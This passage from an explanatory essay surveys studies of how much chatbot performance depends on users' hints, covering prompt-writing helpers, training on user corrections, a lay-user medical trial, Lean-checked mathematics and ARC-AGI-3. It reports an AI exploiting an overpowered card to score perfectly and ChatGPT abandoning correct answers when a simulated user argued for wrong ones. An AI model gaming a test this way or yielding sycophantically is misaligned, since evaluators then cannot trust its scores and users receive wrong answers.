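However, high scores in one game can have a narrow cause. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing Ou's reports, mentions that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. Discovering the card takes some skill, but knowing about it doesn't help in any other game. The models also replay the same part of the same game, so even improvement without such an exploit only shows transfer between very similar tasks.

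ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* tests transfer to new problems even less, since it measures how agents learn from feedback within a single long task. It reports that this learning speed has doubled about every three months across model generations.

### Prompts for problems the helper hasn't seen

A helper who can see the problem can always give too much away, as Topaze did. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) avoided this by having the helper write its advice before the test problems appeared.

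The helper, a small model called Qwen3.5 9B, read ten questions that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had tried to answer, along with the answers and whether each was right. It used this information to write one general prompt, which gpt-oss-20b then applied to a separate set of questions. During training, the researchers rewarded the helper according to how many questions gpt-oss-20b answered correctly with its prompts.

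The table shows gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on unseen questions with prompts from different helpers. Enigmata is a collection of puzzles, BIG-Bench Extra Hard tests multi-step reasoning, and the PlanBench questions are about stacking blocks.

| Who wrote the prompt | Enigmata | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (standard prompt) | 34.8% | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| Qwen before training | 40.3% | 19.7% | 22.3% |
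| Qwen after training | 51.6% | 27.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% |

This experiment does about as well on Kambhampati's three questions as such an experiment can. A model wrote the prompts, a program certified the answers, and the prompts couldn't contain information about the particular problems, so the improvement must have come from something general enough to apply to all of them.

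The trained helper's advice may have been very general. One prompt it wrote contains instructions not to guess, to write out every step, and to check at the end, but nothing about any subject. The researchers ran gpt-oss-20b at its lowest reasoning effort and chose tests on which more effort was known to help. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from the known effect of telling a model to "think step by step", which can raise scores without teaching it anything about the subject.

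The results with other models fit this suspicion. The trained helper read each new model's mistakes on Enigmata and wrote prompts for it. The larger gpt-oss-120b gained 12.3 points on average, but GPT-5 nano gained only 1.2, and three other models did slightly worse than with no help. One of those was Claude Haiku 4.5, which already had a large allowance for reasoning.

The skill of writing prompts did transfer a little. On a logic test the helpers had never seen, the standard prompt scored 48.4%, and prompts from the three trained helpers scored between 53.0% and 54.4%. Prompts from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no special training, scored 59.6%.

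### When corrections change the weights

Training a model on users' corrections changes its weights, so it behaves differently even when the corrections are no longer in its context. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with ordinary chat logs, without anyone grading the answers.

Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers yes and then adds that water is wet, and the user complains. The method goes back to the original answer and calculates how probable each piece of it was, first as the model wrote it and then as if the model had known about the complaint in advance. For piece *i* of the answer, the comparison is

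Aᵢ = log [ P(piece *i*, given the complaint) / P(piece *i*, without it) ]

If the complaint lowers the probability of the unwanted words from 0.6 to 0.06, A is the natural logarithm of 0.06/0.6, or about −2.3. Training then makes those words less likely in future, whereas a positive A would make them more likely. If the user changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the probabilities barely move, so the model learns almost nothing from the exchange.

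The model in effect teaches itself with hindsight, so a correction can teach it only what it can use after reading the correction. If the model doesn't understand a complaint, it will produce much the same probabilities with the complaint as without it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on about 14,000 real conversations and tested them on standard benchmarks, whose questions were not in the conversations. They used one set of chats chosen because users had expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes, and another drawn at random. These are the scores for Qwen3 8B.

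| Test | Before | After chosen chats | After random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness (AlpacaEval) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Corrections can carry over to new requests through changes to the model's weights, but the effect here is small, and changes of a point or less could be chance. With the random chats, scores for maths and knowledge fell slightly. The gains were larger in creative writing and general helpfulness, which suggests that the model learned more about how people like answers to be given than about any subject. The study doesn't follow individual corrections, so it can't show whether explaining one algebra mistake prevented the next.

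The method learned a single user's preferences much faster. One simulated user liked short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 exchanges, the trained model's answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time, and the model soon adapted when the user's preferences were reversed. Another language model both simulated the user and judged the answers, so real people might be harder to please or less consistent.

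The method is fast, but the researchers acknowledge that it can't by itself tell a helpful correction from a harmful one. If a model sycophantically gives way when a user wrongly insists that an answer is mistaken, the wrong answer will look better in hindsight, and training will make the model more likely to give it to all users on the first try.

### Practice and reflection

The commenter's condition fits the evidence fairly well. In the experiments where a lesson outlasted the conversation, the method included a step that served as reflection or practice. Dynamic Cheatsheet saved a method after using it, the RLPE helper looked for a pattern in ten attempts, and Kleine Buening's method reviewed old answers in light of the complaints. No such step follows an ordinary chat, apart from whatever a memory feature stores. A user who wants to keep the benefit of an hour spent correcting a chatbot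 can ask it to write down the lessons, and can then check them and paste them into the next conversation.

A student's reflection helps only that student, but a language model can learn from complaints about another model's answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers in Kleine Buening's chat logs, while the models that learned from the complaints were Qwen and Olmo. When the researchers instead trained a Qwen model to copy the logged answers and ignored the complaints, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

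## Performance without a user who knows the answer

In most of the experiments on hints, the help came from a person or a program that already had the answer. Pfungst dealt with this problem by having Hans questioned by people who didn't know the answer. Researchers can test a chatbot the same way, or go further than Pfungst and remove the user.

### Medical questions from people without medical training

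In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with users who did not know the answers. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had written. In one scenario, an engineering student gets a crippling headache on a night out, caused by bleeding around the brain. The text also mentions regular drinking, a flat shared with six friends and a run of stressful exams, all of which are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

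Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
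|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group, most of whom searched the web, did at least as well as the chatbot users on both questions.

Accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points before participants wrote down an answer, because GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in only 65.7% of its conversations. It fell by roughly another 30 when they answered, because the chatbots usually suggested more than one condition and participants often picked the wrong one or none. Choosing among answers helps least when the person choosing can't assess them, as was the case here.

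Both participants and models contributed to the loss in performance during the conversations. Researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found, according to Nature Asia (2026), that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information and that the models sometimes gave misleading replies. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, told Command R+ about severe stomach pains after a takeaway but not where the pain was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked where it hurt, but Command R+ suggested indigestion, which the participant gave as the answer.

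Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Several experiments described earlier, including the one on instructions that arrive in pieces, used a model as the user, so they may underestimate how much goes wrong with human users.

All three models date from 2024. A newer model might ask about the missing symptom, though the research agents that Wen and colleagues tested in 2026 still tended to continue without asking. Better questions also would not help a user who gets the right condition from the model but writes down a different one.

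### A user who argues for the wrong answer

The participants in the medical study were trying to help, but an earlier experiment used a simulated user who argued for wrong answers. For their 2023 paper *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, Boshi Wang, Xiang Yue and Huan Sun took questions in mathematics, logic and common sense that ChatGPT had answered correctly, and produced a wrong solution to each. A second copy of ChatGPT then played a user who believed the wrong solution. The two were supposed to discuss the question and agree on an answer.

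In debates with a user who argued for a wrong answer, ChatGPT gave up its correct answer in 22% to more than 70% of cases, depending on the set of questions, and often in response to absurd arguments. The researchers designed the debates partly to remove the Clever Hans effect, since a model that follows this user's cues will end up wrong.

They took the failures as a sign that ChatGPT had only a shallow grasp of its own solutions. That may be right for the ChatGPT of 2023, but people also give up correct answers under pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants judged which of three lines matched a fourth. When the rest of the group unanimously gave an obviously wrong answer, participants went along with it about a third of the time, even though they could see the lines perfectly well. Today's firmest chatbots also give way much less often than ChatGPT did in 2023.

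### What it means when users lower the score

Both experiments are evidence against the view that a chatbot's performance comes from its users. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner, but the medical models did better without a layperson, naming a relevant condition in 95% of cases alone and in about a third with a user.

The doctors who wrote the scenarios may have shaped the models' answers slightly, because they knew each diagnosis and included the telling symptoms. A real patient has to decide which symptoms to mention, so 95% probably overstates what the models would achieve with even a very articulate patient. But the participants had the same text and could have copied it into the chat, so the doctors' choice of details can't explain the gap between the two conditions.

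The critics are still right that users shape the answer, but the users in this study made it worse, as Smith did with the rotated board. The study doesn't show what an expert adds. A doctor working with GPT-4o might have done better than either alone, and reports from such experts would mislead a layperson about what to expect.

### Four thousand open problems

Even with no user in the conversation, someone has to write the first prompt, and a person who knows the answer could put a clue in it. An unsolved math problem rules this out because nobody knows the answer.

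On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it reported progress on about 9% of them (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reported that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

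*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's release of results on 372 problems. OpenAI counts 63% of them, or roughly 234, as fully solved and reports results on special cases of another 27%. Most of the results are general proofs. Only 78 are counterexamples, which a model could in principle find by searching for a single object that breaks a conjecture. At least one major result, about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, did not come from the standard procedure and probably took much more computing.

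A model can make many attempts at a problem after a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this into 1 to 20 million pieces of text, enough for the model to try and abandon many approaches. This is the same retrying that a persistent user does in a chat, except that the model, not the user, determines when an approach has failed.

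Many of the proofs can also be checked impartially, because they come with a version written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues put the share with complete Lean proofs at 42%. By November, the Xena Project, a group that encourages mathematicians to use Lean, put the share of papers with checkable code at about 45%. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that paper. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level.

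Such a judge matters more when most attempts fail. Suppose that 9% of 4,000 attempted proofs are right, and that a careful human referee accepts all the right proofs and one in twenty of the wrong ones. The referee would accept 360 right proofs and about 180 wrong ones, so about a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong. Lean has practically no chance of accepting a proof with a false step.

Lean also lets someone who couldn't follow a page of a proof run the checker and rely on the result. But the checker can't determine whether the formal statement expresses the problem that mathematicians had in mind, so someone who understands the problem has to read the statement. This is usually short, and for the zeta result it takes up nine lines in a 199-page paper.

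### Choosing problems and steering answers

OpenAI's staff did choose which 4,000 problems to try and which results to publish, and both choices affect how impressive the release looks. If they had picked problems that suited the model, the 9% success rate would overstate how well it does on open problems in general. If they had published the successes without mentioning the other 3,600 or so problems, readers would have had no success rate.

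Neither choice adds a step to a proof, though. A talent scout who watches 4,000 runners and reports the fastest 372 can mislead people about how fast runners are, but hasn't made anyone run faster. Steering in mathematics would mean telling the model which lemma to try next.

OpenAI's earlier *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a test in which staff did guide the model. In February, they ran an internal model on ten research problems whose authors had kept the solutions private. They sometimes suggested that the model retry an approach that had looked promising. They also asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented, passed its work to ChatGPT and back for checking, and on some problems chose the best of several attempts. They gave it no mathematical ideas of their own, but pointing out which approach looked promising is a hint, and often a valuable one.

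In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it called a selection of results. Willison (2026) noted that the publication omitted the number of problems the model had tried and failed to solve. The October release included that number and a success rate below the 45% mentioned in an earlier announcement.

In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), Gary Marcus, who had endorsed the comparison with psychics, complained that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about its procedure. For example, the model might have written each proof in one go and had Lean check it afterwards, or it might have gone back and forth with Lean many times. He also wrote that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate, though the figure of 4,000 largely resolves that complaint.

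The question about Lean concerns how the model found the proofs. If Lean rejected a hundred drafts before accepting one, the model had help from a verifier, much as GPT-4 did with graph colouring, but it still had no user who knew where the proof was going. The missing prompts matter more to this argument, because OpenAI published them for only ten results. Readers can check whether those prompts add knowledge, which is Kambhampati's third question, but they must trust OpenAI about the rest.

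### Sharing the credit with a mathematician

Google DeepMind took a different approach to two number theory papers it posted on 2 December 2026. According to Radar Digital, a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work, and the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them. One paper proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of *class groups*, which measure how far a number system departs from having unique factorisation into primes.

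A computer has checked the main theorems, so there is no doubt about what they proved. It is less clear how much of the work to credit to Pagano. "Guided" could mean anything from choosing the problem to supplying the central idea, and a finished Lean proof doesn't show who suggested what. Finding out would require the conversations.

Mathematicians have begun to track how much of a result is the AI's work. In early 2026, Google DeepMind proposed a scale that grades each result with a letter for who did the work and a number for how much the result matters. The letter is H for primarily human work, C for a collaboration and A for essentially autonomous work by the AI. The number runs from 0, for negligible novelty, to 4, for a landmark breakthrough. A minor lemma that a model proves by itself gets A1, and a publishable theorem from a joint effort gets C2. Separate grades are useful when a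 company announces a result, because readers tend to conflate its importance with the AI's share of the work.

A single letter is still crude, because one short hint can contribute more to a result than twenty messages about notation do. DeepMind's proposal therefore also includes a card for each result that records the important exchanges between people and the model, so that readers can judge the hints themselves.

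The mathematician Terence Tao has kept a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, more than a thousand questions posed by Paul Erdős. The list separates solutions by AI alone from joint work with humans, and from cases where AI found an existing solution in the literature or translated a human proof into the proof assistant Lean. Tao warns against treating the list as a scoreboard, because the problems vary greatly in difficulty and people report successes far more readily than failures.

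The category for existing solutions is important because some problems marked as open have already been solved. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (January 2026), Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe running a version of Gemini on 700 Erdős problems marked as open. Experts graded 200 of its candidate solutions and found 63 technically correct, but 50 of those relied on a reading of the question that made it trivial, which Lean would not have caught. The other 13 answered the question Erdős had meant, but eight of those problems already had published solutions.

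The people who prompted Gemini on those eight problems didn't know the answers, so they couldn't have steered it to them. But the answers already existed, and Gemini might have read them in training. Ruling that out too requires new problems.

The human and AI shares of a result may also become harder to separate. Willison points to Tao's idea of "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines split complex problems into parts, with people doing the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical work. A single letter for the whole result would then describe each contribution poorly.

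### Familiar problems under strange names

Kambhampati's group made an old planning problem, Blocks World, look new by changing its vocabulary. "Pick up" became "attack", "stack" became "overcome", and the condition that the robot's hand is empty became "harmony". The rules stayed the same, so swapping the words turns a plan for one version into a plan for the other.

A model that relies on having read about blocks will do worse on the disguised version, and the size of the drop suggests how much it relied on that reading. GPT-4's accuracy fell drastically on the disguised version.

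In September 2024, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati repeated the test with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* They used one version with the misleading words and another with random strings in place of the names. Corrêa and colleagues also compared real names with random strings, testing Gemini 3.1 Pro on larger and more varied planning tasks. The last column shows the disguised score as a share of the ordinary one.

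| Model and disguise | Ordinary names | Disguised | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, misleading words | 40% | 4% | 10% |
| o1-preview, misleading words | 97.8% | 52.8% | 54% |
| o1-preview, random strings | 97.8% | 37.3% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings | 68% | 64% | 94% |

Gemini's lower score on ordinary names reflects the harder tasks. It kept nearly all of that score when the names were changed, which is the relevant comparison. The test that supported Kambhampati's case about retrieval in 2023 now gives roughly the result we would expect from a system that works from the rules.

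But Gemini also recognised some of the task types from their structure, which changing the vocabulary can't prevent. A planning problem with new names still has the same structure as planning problems covered in textbooks.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 goes further by withholding the rules. It is the third set of tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, whose first set supplied the grid puzzles in the experiment on teachers and students. The new tests, released in March 2026, are small turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid. The player isn't told what the controls do, what the objects are or how to win, and has to find out by acting and watching what changes. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on whether the player succeeds and how few actions it needs, so trying everything at random is a poor strategy.

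Nobody corrects the model while it plays. The game supplies information with every move, but the model gets only the information its own choice of moves reveals, and the game does not steer it towards the answer.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* from September 2026. Its score on ARC Prize's private games depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what goes into its context. In the standard harness, only the notes that the model saved carried over from one request to the next. The other harness also preserved the model's earlier reasoning and compressed it when the conversation grew long.

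| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had seen the same thing with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the model solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up.

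The weights were the same in both columns, and the second harness gave the model no information about the games. It only gave Astra back what Astra had already worked out. Similarly, in an ordinary chat, a user who pastes in the useful part of an earlier conversation may get a much better answer and feel responsible for it. In a sense the user would be, since the model couldn't have fetched the text itself, but the ideas in it would be the model's.

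ARC Prize also examined how Astra played and found that it wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. Mitchell had asked for the right answer for the right reason. A written set of rules that predicts what happens next in a game is close to what most people would want from a player who understood it.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December with the more generous harness. The winner of the foundation's own competition, which requires entries to be open source and run offline, scored 72.56%.

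These scores are good evidence that the models can handle a new game, but weaker evidence about new kinds of task, because some of the games are public and a developer can build thousands more in the same style and train on them. The winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2, the previous set, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and part of a rise like that usually comes from entrants getting to know the format.

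### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

In every test that the models passed without a user, a program could check whether they had succeeded. Lean checked the proofs, a validator checked the plans, and the game advanced to the next level. Researchers call such tasks *verifiable*. Most requests to chatbots are *open-ended*, such as those for career advice, a marketing plan or a judgement about which of two arguments is better.

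*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of task. All three accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Marcus similarly said that the October mathematics might come from clever use of Lean in a field where answers can be checked, and might not extend to other fields.

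There are good reasons to expect models to perform better on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Training a model by rewarding right answers requires a way to recognise them millions of times. A computer can easily do this for a proof or a program, but a marketing plan has to be scored by people or another model, and both can give higher scores to the version that sounds better. The same difference appears when someone uses the model. An agent can run its code and try again, but it gets no such feedback in the conversation when its career advice is bad.

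In the medical study, the models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right course of action in only 56.3%. Naming a condition is much like answering an exam question, while deciding whether someone should wait until Monday or call an ambulance requires weighing a small chance of disaster against an unnecessary night in hospital. Doctors can disagree about that decision.

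The size of the gap is hard to measure because the obstacle to training on open-ended tasks also makes performance on them hard to score. A low score may reflect a poor answer or a grader with different taste, and a high score may reflect fluent writing. The range of tasks that can be checked reliably also changes over time. Referees used to take months to check a 199-page proof, and mathematicians sometimes argued for years about whether a long proof was complete. Computers can now do much of this checking using Lean, but there is no equivalent tool for judging a wedding speech.

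In open-ended work, the user usually judges the answer. The Boston consultants, for example, had no program to check GPT-4's recommendation. A blind test is still possible, but it needs human judges. An experimenter could have some consultants work with the model and others without it, remove the names, and ask experienced managers to rank the recommendations without telling them which ones involved the model.
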